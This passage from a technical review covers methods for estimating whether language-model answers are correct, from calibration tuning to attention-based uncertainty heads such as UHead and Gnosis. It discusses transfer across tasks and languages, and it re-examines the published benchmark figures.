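Transfer from multiple choice to free text was harder than the reverse, and the frozen probe failed at it. LoRA + Prompt trained only on multiple-choice answers even beat a probe trained on free-text answers, so the design mattered more here than training on the right format. This is useful because a program can grade multiple-choice answers with almost no effort.

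A likely reason for the asymmetry is that a multiple-choice question lists the alternatives, so an estimator can compare the chosen option with the others. A free-text answer has no listed alternatives, and it can be wrong in ways that an exam option rarely is, such as being too vague or answering a different question. Random guessing is also right 25% of the time with four options but almost never in free text, so an estimator trained on multiple choice may overestimate how often free-text answers are right.

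This also suggests why lowering confidence estimates alone could improve ECE in the workshop version, where Kapoor and colleagues trained on multiple choice and tested on free text. When a model is right less often, lower estimates are closer to its actual accuracy, even if they don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

### Questions with no answer

A good estimator should also give a low score when nobody could answer the question correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset of 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. The unanswerable questions include philosophical ones, such as "What is a happy life?", and subjective ones, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?"

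Kapoor and colleagues had their models answer both answerable and unanswerable questions and then scored the answers. The tuned models' probabilities were calibrated on the answerable questions. On the unanswerable ones, they gave lower confidence than the zero-shot question produced.

Part of this could come from a general drop in confidence. If the zero-shot scores were too high everywhere, lowering all of them would improve calibration on the answerable questions and reduce confidence on the unanswerable ones. A stricter measure would be how often an answerable question gets a higher score than an unanswerable one, because lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't change that.

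SelfAware is also a flawed test of self-knowledge because its labels depend only on the question, as Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. The question about mountains counts as unanswerable whether the respondent is a model with one billion parameters, one with 70 billion or a person. Recognising such a question requires reading comprehension but no information about what the respondent knows. This criticism of the dataset's name seems right to me, but an estimator that can spot these questions still helps a program decide when to withhold an answer.

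### Sixty-two programming problems

None of the 16 training benchmarks involves programming. For the hardest test of transfer, Kapoor and colleagues asked three models to write Python solutions to 62 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The problems came from the practice site LeetCode, which rates them as easy. A solution counted as correct only if it passed every test case. The researchers kept the temperature they had fitted on the original benchmarks, so they did not adjust any part of the estimator for code.

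| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, zero-shot question | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt | ECE, zero-shot question | ECE, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 (3.2%) | 0.569 | 0.800 | 41.0% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 17 (27.4%) | 0.662 | 0.851 | 70.2% | 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 (21.0%) | 0.471 | 0.702 | 52.7% | 56.1% |

Tuning improved AUROC for all three models, but the LLaMA-2 result is based on only two correct programs. Each is compared with the same 60 wrong programs, so each accounts for half of the 120 comparisons, and moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower AUROC by 0.5. The improvement from 0.569 to 0.800 is therefore almost no evidence by itself that tuning helped LLaMA-2.

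The Mistral results are more reliable. A standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.06 for Mistral 7B's AUROC of 0.851, and about 0.09 for the Instruct version's 0.702. Both gains are large compared with these standard errors, though 62 problems are too few to measure the gains precisely. The adapters probably learned something that helps to rank programs.

Calibration improved only for Mistral 7B. Its ECE before tuning was 70.2%, close to the 72.6% it would have scored by rating every program 100% likely to be correct. This suggests that the untuned model rated nearly all of its programs as almost certainly correct. Tuning cut the ECE to 21.4%, only slightly better than the 22.6% it would have scored by giving every program a 50% chance.

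The same constant guess would have had a calibration error of 46.8% for LLaMA-2 and 29.0% for Mistral 7B Instruct. The tuned LLaMA-2 estimator did no better, and the tuned Instruct estimator did much worse. Kapoor and colleagues describe calibration as slightly degraded for these two models, which is fair compared with the zero-shot question, but the size of the error matters more to a user. The tuned LLaMA-2 estimator must have given programs an average chance of between 43% and 50% of being correct, when 97% of them failed.

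### Why ranking can survive when calibration fails

A change in how often the model succeeds is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose right answers in the new task produce the same signals as right answers in training, and wrong answers do too, so that only the mix changes. Let a be the share of right answers in training and b the share in the new task. If the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), the correct adjustment is:

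new odds = old odds × [b / (1 − b)] / [a / (1 − a)]

If an estimator is trained where 40% of answers are right and then used on a task where 3.2% are right, an answer it rates at 70% should get about 10%, and one it rates at 30% should get about 2%. Every estimate is far too high, but the corrected estimates rank the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it multiplies the log odds by a constant, which moves estimates toward or away from 50% but never across it. A change in the mix adds a constant to the log odds instead. Platt scaling could make the correction because it fits both a multiplier and an added constant, but it needs graded answers from the new task.

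Programs surely differ from exam answers in more than their success rate, so the formula explains only part of the coding result. But a larger experiment shows the same pattern. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to judge eight models' answers to MMLU questions, then tested it on TriviaQA against an estimator trained on TriviaQA itself.

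| Estimator, tested on TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 2.3% |
| Trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 10.5% |
| Trained on MMLU, then recalibrated on 5% of the TriviaQA data | 0.896 | 3.1% |

The comparison somewhat favors the MMLU estimator, because it was trained on eight models' answers and the TriviaQA estimator on a single model's. Changing datasets may therefore still have hurt performance, even though the AUROCs are equal. But recalibrating on the 5%, only roughly 700 graded answers, removed most of the excess calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when P(IK), trained only on trivia, ranked arithmetic questions well but gave them poor probabilities.

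Someone who moves an estimator to a new task may be able to use its ranking right away to decide which answers to check first. Before applying a rule such as "accept anything above 80%", they should grade some answers from the new task to see how often those rated around 80% are correct.

### Judging the answer or recognising hard topics

Kapoor and colleagues propose two explanations for how an adapter can learn so much from a few thousand graded answers. It may judge whether the answer fits the question, recognise topics on which the model often fails, or do both. They illustrate the difference with a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. Someone who speaks only English could record how often Alice makes mistakes in each language, then recognise a language by its sound and look up her error rate. Learning the languages would take more work but give better predictions.

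Existing datasets make the shortcut easy to learn. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can score well just by identifying the subject, as Seo and colleagues point out. On ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, they found that LLaMA-3-8B tended to get nearly all the questions in a domain right or nearly all of them wrong. A predictor can also use the form of a question, since a guess between two options is right half the time. The training mix for calibration tuning combined yes-or-no questions, science exams and mathematics problems, so an adapter could have learned a good deal about the model's likely accuracy by recognising which benchmark a question came from.

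The transfer tests are some evidence that the adapter learned more than a record of error rates by subject. Such a record would have had almost no entries for economics and none for programming, yet ranking held up in both. The adapter could still be using general signs of difficulty, such as a problem's length or the number of steps it requires.

### Training on swapped answers

To separate the two explanations, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the model's answers in the training set with incorrect options but kept the original labels, which recorded whether the model had answered correctly. For example, if the model had correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia, the altered set might give Sydney as the answer and still label it "correct". Since every answer in the altered set is wrong, the answers no longer help to predict the labels, and the adapter can learn only which questions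 the model tends to get right.

Across three instruction-tuned models, adapters trained this way did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, but significantly worse than LoRA + Prompt trained on those answers. An estimator can therefore do surprisingly well by recognising difficult questions, but the full method also uses the answer.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The altered examples hide the answer, but they also train the adapter to label wrong answers as correct. This could damage a useful ability the base model already had and make the answer look more important than it is. Replacing free-text answers also removes their original wording. A model may write differently when it is likely to be wrong, and an adapter could learn to recognize those differences without assessing whether the answer is true.

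Xiao and colleagues avoid the first problem by leaving information out instead of replacing it. They trained estimators on the question alone, on the question with the chosen option, and on the question with the full response. Adding the chosen option raised prediction accuracy by about 4 percentage points for estimators trained on a single model's answers, and by about 7 points for one trained on eight models' answers. Showing the full response helped further, which they attribute to phrasing, such as the difference between "4" and "I believe the answer is 4". As in the swapped-answer experiment, both the question and the answer mattered, and the results suggest that wording is a third source of information.

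### Sentence embeddings and a stronger examiner

Kapoor and colleagues also asked whether an estimator needs access to the model that wrote the answer. They trained classifiers on embeddings from sBERT, a small model that represents sentences as vectors, and from OpenAI's embedding model. On open-ended MMLU, these classifiers performed about as well as the probe trained on the hidden states of LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B. Training adapters in the language model worked much better than either method.

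Neither embedding contains any record of what happened inside LLaMA-2 as it answered. If the embeddings predict LLaMA-2's errors as well as its own last layer does, the probe's success probably came mostly from the text of the question and answer. This may also be why the probe transferred so poorly from multiple choice to free text. However, the comparison covers only last-layer probes.

Azaria and Mitchell seem to have found the opposite, since their classifier did far better on hidden states than on BERT's sentence vectors. Differences in the data probably explain this. Most of Azaria and Mitchell's statements came in true and false versions, so a statement's topic gave almost no clue to whether it was true. In MMLU, a question's topic helps predict whether a model will answer it correctly, and general-purpose embeddings represent topics well.

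Kapoor and colleagues also trained one model to judge another's answers. Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B achieved on its own answers, probably because Mistral was the stronger model and could more often tell that an answer was wrong. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with two larger models. Qwen2.5-72B, which scored higher on MMLU, judged Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did, but its advantage disappeared when they showed the models only the questions.

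Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the estimates are probably not specific to the model that wrote the answers. This disagrees with Kadavath and colleagues, who connected such estimates to self-knowledge. The experiments show that an estimator can work well without the answering model's hidden states. But they don't show that LLaMA-2 lacks private information about its own errors, since Mistral's wider knowledge could have outweighed it.

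Models also tend to fail on the same questions, so one model can predict another's errors partly by predicting its own. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that similar-sized models agreed on about 75% to 80% of questions. Where they disagreed, a model's own hidden states gave a small advantage in predicting its errors on factual questions and none in mathematics.

One strong open model could therefore score the answers of many others, including commercial models that don't expose their hidden states, as long as someone grades a small set of answers from each. The advantage of scoring with a more knowledgeable model should shrink as the answering model gets stronger, and it isn't available for the strongest model.

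## Claim-level heads that read attention maps

Calibration tuning gives one probability to a whole answer. That suits an exam question but not a biography, which usually mixes true and false statements. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva et al., 2025) gives the example of a short biography of the actor Eugene Levy, written by Mistral 7B. The text correctly calls Levy a Canadian actor born in Hamilton, Ontario, but then credits him with playing Jim Ignatowski, a character from a sitcom he was not in. A reader given a P(correct) of 0.7 for the whole text wouldn't know which of these statements to check.

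Whole-response labels would also be nearly useless for training. Mistral's biographies contained about 21 checkable statements each, and 74% of those statements were right. If the errors were independent, only about one biography in 550 would have none. Errors probably cluster, so the real share is higher, but almost every label would still be "incorrect".

Shelmanov and colleagues therefore score each claim separately. Their uncertainty head, UHead, is attached to a frozen model and estimates the probability that a claim is false, or 1 − P(correct).

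### From prompts to labelled claims

The training data started from 3,300 prompts asking for biographies of fairly famous people. The researchers chose them because a small model would get some facts about them right but would often make mistakes. The model under study wrote all the answers, which avoids the mismatch Azaria and Mitchell encountered between assembled statements and a model's own text.

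OpenAI's GPT-4o then split each biography into atomic claims, such as "Levy was born in Hamilton", and the pipeline recorded which tokens expressed each one. Some other detectors label only entities such as names and dates. GPT-4o first reasoned at length about whether each claim was true, then reduced its conclusion to one word: supported, unsupported or unknown. "Unknown" was for claims too general to check. Shelmanov and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that reasoning first worked substantially better than asking for the verdict straight away.

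Labelling one model's 3,300 biographies cost about $100. For Mistral, this produced 68,241 labelled claims, at roughly a seventh of a cent each. A typical head took around 150 GPU-hours to train, including the search for good settings.

The researchers checked some of GPT-4o's labels against human judgements. GPT-4o was right on 97% of 97 English claims, 91% of 100 Chinese claims, 89% of 275 Russian claims and 83% of 98 German claims. The German score is only slightly better than the 81% that calling every claim true would have scored, since about 19% of those claims were false. In Chinese, where 35% were false, doing the same would have scored only 65%.

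The pipeline also gives GPT-4o no reference text to check claims against, unlike the grader that Kapoor and colleagues used. If GPT-4o makes the same factual error as Mistral, it labels the false claim as true. The same pipeline labelled the test sets, so the results below measure agreement with GPT-4o.

### The lookback ratio

UHead's main input is attention weights. Mistral 7B, for example, has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, and each of these 1,024 heads computes its own set of weights. Attention heads are part of the language model, whereas an uncertainty head is attached to it afterwards. In each attention head, a token's weights sum to one.

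Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, had already used these weights to detect a narrower kind of error, in which a model has the right facts in a supplied document but contradicts or embellishes them. They guessed that this happens more often when the model draws on its own recent words instead of the document. For each attention head they computed:

lookback ratio = average weight on prompt tokens / (average weight on prompt tokens + average weight on generated tokens)

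Suppose a 400-token prompt receives 80% of a head's attention and 50 generated tokens receive the other 20%. The average weight per token is 0.002 for the prompt and 0.004 for the generated text, so the ratio is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.004), or 1/3. Because the ratio compares averages per token, it can be low even when most of the attention goes to the prompt. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a linear classifier on these averages.

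They tested it on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, using GPT-4o to mark the errors in its summaries and answers. The most realistic version scored chunks of eight tokens, with no advance information about where the errors began and ended.

| Classifier trained on question answering | AUROC on question answering | AUROC on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, 28th layer | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.871 | 0.661 |

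The classifier using hidden states did much better than the one using lookback ratios on the task they were trained on, but worse on the new task. This was early evidence that attention features transfer better, though neither classifier transferred well. The difference mostly disappeared when GPT-4o's annotations supplied the boundaries of the errors. Lookback ratios then did slightly better when the classifiers were trained on questions and tested on summaries (0.853 against 0.836), and slightly worse in the other direction (0.820 against 0.847).

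The original reasoning doesn't fully apply to biographies written from memory, because a prompt such as "Tell me a bio of Eugene Levy" contains no facts for the model to attend to.

### Thousands of numbers per token

Shelmanov and colleagues thought that averaging threw away useful information, so UHead takes the raw weights. For each token, it collects the attention paid to each of the k previous tokens, in every layer and every attention head. With Mistral's dimensions, the size of this list is:

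32 layers × 32 heads × k = 2,048 numbers for k = 2, or 5,120 for k = 5

The best k was 2 for Mistral and Google's Gemma 2, and 5 for Llama 3.1. UHead also uses the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which show whether one token was clearly the most likely or several were close. Gnosis, a later head, instead summarises attention across a whole response.

With k = 2, most of these numbers measure how strongly each token depends on the one or two before it, not on the prompt. It isn't obvious why that should reveal a false claim. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on UHead, give an example in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer included a falcon.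 One attention head in the 29th layer gave fairly high weight to the preceding token throughout the sentence, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply.

They suggest that a model without a firm fact to report relies more on its expectations about what usually comes next, and less on the words immediately before. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation between attention and errors. Attention could also drop because names and objects, where factual errors tend to occur, behave differently from ordinary words. The difference in attention they measured between right and wrong answers almost vanished beyond the two preceding tokens, which fits the small values of k.

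Only some attention heads help predict whether a claim is false. In Mistral, even the strongest head had a correlation of only about 0.3 with false claims. Shelmanov and colleagues ranked all 1,024 heads by this correlation and retrained UHead on the best ones. Its PR-AUC was 0.646 with the top 128 heads, about the same as the 0.641 with all of them, but fell to 0.597 with 16 heads and 0.375 with one. Discarding seven-eighths of the attention features would apparently save memory without hurting performance.

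Before UHead, the detector Factoscope (He and colleagues, 2024) used different signals. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into token probabilities. Factoscope does this at every layer, which gives a rough view of what the model would have written had it stopped there. It records the leading candidates at each layer, how similar they are from one layer to the next, and the reciprocal of the rank each layer gives to the token the model finally chose. A token that ranks 50th halfway through the model and first at the end gets values of 1/50 and 1. Factoscope also uses the hidden states themselves, and Shelmanov and colleagues found that the other features added little to them.

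### How the head scores one claim

UHead first uses a single layer to shrink each token's long list of numbers, to 768 numbers in the Mistral version. It then adds one learned vector to every token that belongs to the claim being scored. The head needs this marker to score a claim about Levy's birthplace separately from one about Levy's television roles.

A one- or two-layer transformer, the same kind of network as the language model, processes the whole marked sequence. This lets each token's representation include information from the rest of the text, even from much further back than k tokens. UHead averages the representations of the claim's tokens and feeds the average to a two-layer classifier, which estimates the probability that the claim is false. It then moves the marker to the next claim and repeats the process.

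The head has around 10 million weights and takes up 40 megabytes. It added 4.9% to the time Mistral took to generate 800 texts containing 18,852 claims. That figure excludes splitting the texts into claims. Shelmanov and colleagues argue that a small specialised model could do this with negligible overhead, but they used GPT-4o, so anyone deploying the head would have to build that model or pay for GPT-4o. They also released heads that score individual tokens and don't require splitting the text into claims.

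Most of the UHead's gain over a linear classifier came from combining the features nonlinearly, and the transformer added less. On the validation biographies, a linear classifier with the same inputs had a PR-AUC of 0.556, a simple neural network 0.626 and the full UHead 0.642.

UHead trains with cross-entropy, which should make its output a probability, but there is a complication. False claims are a minority, so the researchers tried counting each one up to five times as heavily in the loss. With a weight of w on false claims, and a true error rate of q among claims that look the same to the head, the output p that minimises the expected loss is no longer q:

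p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 4 and q = 0.2, the best output is 0.5, so a head trained this way would assign a 50% chance of error to claims that are false only 20% of the time. The ranking of claims doesn't change, and one can invert the formula to recover q. But the main results use PR-AUC, which depends only on ranking, so they don't show whether UHead's probabilities are calibrated.

### Biographies and seven other subjects

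The strongest untrained method in most of the tests was Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), from an overlapping group of researchers. It is meant to ignore uncertainty unrelated to whether a claim is true. Suppose a model has written "Levy was born in" and gives "1946" a probability of 0.5, "1947" 0.2 and "Hamilton" 0.3. "Hamilton" would give a place instead of a date, so it doesn't contradict "1946". CCP excludes such alternatives using a second model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The probability of "1946" becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71, and CCP multiplies these values across the claim.

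The trained baselines were Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, Lookback Lens and Factoscope, all trained on the same biographies as UHead. The Factoscope baseline used Factoscope's features with UHead's architecture, so it tests the features more than the original system. Each test set had 100 prompts about famous examples of its subject. All scores are PR-AUC for finding Mistral 7B's false claims.

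| Test subject | Random | Best untrained method | Best trained rival | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.61 (Factoscope) | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 (Factoscope) | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 (Factoscope) | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.42 (Factoscope) | 0.49 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.32 (Factoscope) | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 (Azaria and Mitchell) | 0.56 |
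| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 (Azaria and Mitchell) | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.30 (Lookback Lens) | 0.37 |

UHead came first on every subject except landmarks, and it beat the untrained methods by a wide margin on every subject. Its lead over the best trained rival was clear on movies but within the margin of error on cities, where the standard deviations were close to 0.03. With Llama 3.1 8B, UHead led on most subjects, though Factoscope was slightly ahead on inventions and Lookback Lens on events.

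How much of its advantage UHead lost outside biographies depends on how one adjusts for the different error rates. As a share of the distance from the random baseline to a perfect score, UHead covered 52% on biographies, 41% on movies and 25% on landmarks. By this measure, it lost between a fifth and a half of its advantage on new subjects. As a multiple of the random baseline, its score was higher on movies (4.7 times) than on biographies (2.3 times), but the lower baseline for movies left more room for a high multiple.

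### Whether attention features explain the result

Shelmanov and colleagues trained UHead on several sets of features and compared them on held-out biographies. The scores are PR-AUC multiplied by 100.

| Features given to UHead | PR-AUC × 100 |
|---|---|
| Attention and probabilities | 64.2 |
| Attention only | 61.7 |
| Lookback ratios | 60.9 |
| Attention, probabilities and hidden states | 58.9 |
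| Factoscope features | 58.8 |
| Hidden states only | 58.2 |

The most informative result is in the fourth row, where adding hidden states to the best features lowered the score by more than five points, although the head could in principle have ignored them. The likely cause is overfitting. Versions that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while attention-based versions sometimes had not done so after ten. Shelmanov explains why in *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where the work was based. Hidden states carry a lot of information about the topic, so a detector tends to memorise which topics the model handles well instead of learning a general sign of confidence.

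The main results only partly support this explanation, under which attention features should hold up better when the topic changes. Lookback Lens was slightly ahead of Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state classifier on biographies, but averaged over the seven new subjects, its PR-AUC was 0.34 and the classifier's was 0.35. The comparison is not quite fair, because Lookback Lens is a linear model and the classifier is a small neural network. UHead's lead over the Factoscope version, which shares its architecture, grew from 0.05 on biographies to an average of 0.07 on the new subjects. Attention features therefore seem to transfer somewhat better, though a good classifier on hidden states also transferred.

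The advantage is clearer across languages. The researchers trained heads for Gemma 2 9B on English biographies and tested them on biographies in three other languages.

| Language | Random | Best untrained method | Azaria and Mitchell | Lookback Lens | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Russian | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
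| German | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

On Chinese, the hidden-state classifier did worse than the best untrained method, while both attention-based detectors did better. Attention weights contain no vocabulary, so a head that reads them depends less on the language it was trained on. Shelmanov suggests that the attention patterns that accompany invented facts may be similar across languages. On Russian, UHead and Lookback Lens performed about equally well. The German results are the least certain because the labels were weak.

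None of these comparisons includes a classifier that reads only the text of the claim. In Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, sentence embeddings predicted a model's errors about as well as its last hidden state did. Some kinds of claim in a biography, such as the years a programme aired, are surely wrong more often than others, such as a person's profession. A text classifier could learn that without access to the model, and testing one would show how close it comes to UHead's 0.66.

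### How different the new subjects were

Shelmanov and colleagues tested UHead on seven new subjects, all of which called for short encyclopaedia entries full of names, dates and places, as biographies do. The prompts had forms such as "Tell me about the landmark" or "Tell me about the book and its author", and the researchers asked language models to list the 100 most famous examples of each. The tests in other languages used biographies again. Shelmanov and colleagues nevertheless describe UHead as highly robust to prompts outside its training domain.

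Question answering was a bigger change, and the gains were smaller. UHead's PR-AUC was 0.359 on the science questions of SciQ, compared with 0.314 for CCP. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it was 0.420, compared with 0.408 for perplexity. On the medical questions of MedQUAD, UHead scored 0.555, slightly below the 0.561 from using the probability of the claim's tokens alone. The medical result is the most worrying, since people would want such a detector in medicine.

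The researchers also added other subjects to the training data, always leaving out the one they were testing.

| Test subject | Trained on biographies | Trained on biographies and six other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.487 | 0.489 |
| Movies | 0.466 | 0.479 |
| Inventions | 0.485 | 0.482 |
| Books | 0.395 | 0.404 |
| Artworks | 0.561 | 0.572 |
| Landmarks | 0.340 | 0.338 |
| Events | 0.369 | 0.387 |

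The largest gain was under two points, and results on two subjects got marginally worse. Shelmanov and colleagues take this as a sign that more varied data could help further. It could equally mean that the seven subjects are so alike that the head had already learned from biographies most of what it could learn from the others. The additions were also small, roughly 600 texts on top of 3,300 biographies. Adding summaries, translations or mathematics would better test whether variety helps, and Shelmanov and colleagues say that translation and summarisation need further study. Vazhentsev and colleagues, including Shelmanov, later wrote that trained detectors often fail to generalise to new data or tasks, and gave this as a reason to develop a method that needs no labels.

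Moving between models was easier. The researchers ran the labelled biographies that Mistral had written through Gemma 2 and trained a Gemma head on the resulting attention weights. On Gemma's own biographies, this head had a PR-AUC of 0.435, compared with 0.461 for a head trained on Gemma's own text and 0.307 for CCP. The researchers call the 2.6-point loss substantial and recommend new data for every model. That is sensible at $100 a model, but the loss is small compared with the gain over CCP. Such a small loss also suggests that much of what the head detects is how a model's attention responds to a false statement, whichever model wrote it.

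### A Persian medical model

*Gaokerena* (Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani et al., 2026) applied the method to two Persian medical models with 8 billion parameters. Gaokerena-V was trained on medical articles and doctors' answers, and Gaokerena-R on examples of medical reasoning.

A consistency check gave a good reason to use a trained head. Several models answered 168 questions from an Iranian medical exam five times each. Med-Gemma, a medical model from Google, chose the same option all five times on every question but got only 37.5% of them right, so agreement between its answers could not help identify its errors.

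They first translated the English training data into Persian. This changed the meaning of some claims and made it hard to match each claim to the right tokens, so they started again with 1,600 Persian questions. Both models answered every question, and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled 60,434 claims from one model's answers and 54,209 from the other's. About 18% of the claims were false. The heads had the same design as UHead, with k = 3 and the four highest token probabilities.

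| Test result | Gaokerena-V | Gaokerena-R |
|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Random PR-AUC | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| False claims flagged (recall) | 58% | 81% |
| Flagged claims that were false (precision) | 45% | 30% |

The two heads ranked claims about equally well. The differences in the last two rows come mostly from where each head's threshold happened to fall. Ghassabi and colleagues note that each test used only 50 responses and that claims from the same response tend to be right or wrong together, so the figures are less precise than they would be with nearly 2,000 independent claims. The labels also came from a general-purpose model rather than doctors.

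They describe the head's output as calibrated, which is doubtful. They weighted false claims 4.64 times as heavily as true ones for Gaokerena-V and 4.53 times for Gaokerena-R, so by the formula above an output of 0.5 corresponds to an error rate of about 18%, the average for the whole dataset. They don't report a calibration measure that could settle this.

The UHead recipe therefore worked in a new language and a specialised field when researchers retrained the head on new data from there. That is encouraging after the failure on MedQUAD, but Ghassabi and colleagues didn't test whether a head trained on English biographies would find errors in Persian medical answers.

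### Scoring steps of reasoning

Many of the UHead researchers then moved from factual claims to reasoning steps. In *Reasoning with Confidence*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a head with 9.8 million weights to judge each step of a model's reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B solve 10,800 mathematics problems three times each, and either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself labelled the steps, given the correct final answer. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human labels on 95% of steps from a large mathematics dataset, and on 87% to 99% of steps in smaller samples from other tasks.

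The head still performed better when it averaged over a step than when it scored tokens separately. On their project page, Ni and colleagues report a PR-AUC across all datasets of 0.604 with averaging, 0.580 with separate token scores and 0.509 for a linear probe.

Training used only mathematics, but the tests also covered planning (arranging trips, meetings and calendars) and general-knowledge questions. This is a much bigger change than going from people to landmarks. The usual way to grade reasoning steps is with a process reward model, a separate language model trained for the task. In the published version, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* (2026), the heads matched or beat process reward models up to 810 times their size across the three areas. Part of this success comes from comparing the heads with weak models on the unfamiliar tasks,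 since reward models trained on mathematics often do poorly elsewhere. Still, the results are better evidence of transfer than the original UHead tests.

*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, borrows the marking of tokens and uses it to mark the final conclusion of a chain of reasoning. It reads hidden states instead of attention maps, and a second stage adjusts the score according to whether the earlier steps support the conclusion. The paper reports cutting ECE by up to 45% relative to other methods, whereas the UHead tests did not measure calibration.

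Ni and colleagues also use the scores to choose among the model's outputs. In one version, the model produces several complete solutions, and the program keeps the one whose weakest step has the highest score. In another, the model writes five candidates for each step and continues from the highest-scoring one. Both versions leave the language model's weights frozen, but the scores now affect which answers reach the user, so errors in the head can make those answers worse.

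## Gnosis, a head that reads the whole response of a frozen model

A model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers a competition mathematics problem, and it can make a mistake anywhere in that reasoning. UHead's attention features describe only how each token attends to the few tokens before it. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a head that takes hidden states and attention weights from the entire prompt and response and outputs one P(correct) for the final answer.

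The researchers attached Gnosis to five frozen models. Four are from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, and have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The fifth is gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion.

### Shrinking a response to a fixed size

A long response produces far too much data for a small network to read directly. Each attention head computes an attention map, a table with one row and one column per token. For 12,000 tokens, a single map has 144 million entries, and a model has hundreds of attention heads. Gnosis therefore shrinks all the data to a fixed size before its trained part does most of the processing.

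Gnosis uses hidden states from only the last layer and pools them into 192 positions, so each position summarises about 62 tokens of a 12,000-token response. It shrinks each attention map to a 256 by 256 grid, where each cell covers roughly 47 by 47 tokens for a response of that length. To save time and memory, it uses the maps from only one layer in five.

Ghasemabadi and Niu tested these choices on the smallest model, using versions of the head that read only hidden states or only attention. Both versions had an AUROC of 0.92 at the chosen sizes. Halving the number of hidden-state positions lowered it to 0.89. Shrinking the attention grid to 64 by 64 lowered it to 0.68, and reading only the first and last layers lowered it to 0.64. Larger sizes didn't help. These scores match the single-input results on the main mathematics test, so the researchers seem to have compared designs on the same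 problems used for the headline results, which would make those results slightly optimistic.

### From two encoders to one probability

The hidden-state encoder treats the 192 positions as a signal that changes over time. It first applies convolutions, small filters that combine each position with its neighbours at several spacings, to pick up both abrupt and gradual changes. Attention layers then let all 192 positions exchange information, and a few learned queries combine the result into one short vector. Replacing this encoder with a small network that received only the average of the hidden states lowered AUROC from 0.92 to 0.82.

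The attention encoder describes each shrunken map in two ways. A small convolutional network processes it like an image, and a set of formulas measures properties such as how widely the attention spreads, how much stays close to the diagonal (where tokens attend to nearby tokens), and whether the pattern is smooth or fragmented. The encoder then arranges these descriptions in a grid by layer and attention head, labels each with its position, and mixes information along the rows and columns. Without the mixing, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.84, so the attention heads together seem to contain information that is missing from each head alone.

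A gated network combines the two vectors. The gate can give more weight to attention features for one response and to hidden states for another. A sigmoid turns the network's output into a probability. The whole head has about 5 million parameters, roughly half as many as UHead.

Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds to score a response, whether the limit on response length is 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. A reward model with 8 billion parameters took 930 milliseconds at the lower limit and 2,465 at the higher one. The 25 milliseconds probably leave out the time spent shrinking the attention maps, because shrinking a map means reading every entry, and a map for 24,000 tokens has four times as many entries as one for 12,000. Fast attention software doesn't write out full maps, so anyone deploying Gnosis would need to modify that software. The version that reads only hidden states would avoid this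 problem.

### Training for $25

Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate head for each model on that model's own graded answers. Each model answered about 14,000 competition problems from DAPO-Math-17k twice and 40,000 TriviaQA questions once, for a total of roughly 68,000 responses. A program extracted each final answer and compared it with the reference answer. The researchers discarded responses without a valid final answer and trained the heads on the rest for two passes with cross-entropy loss.

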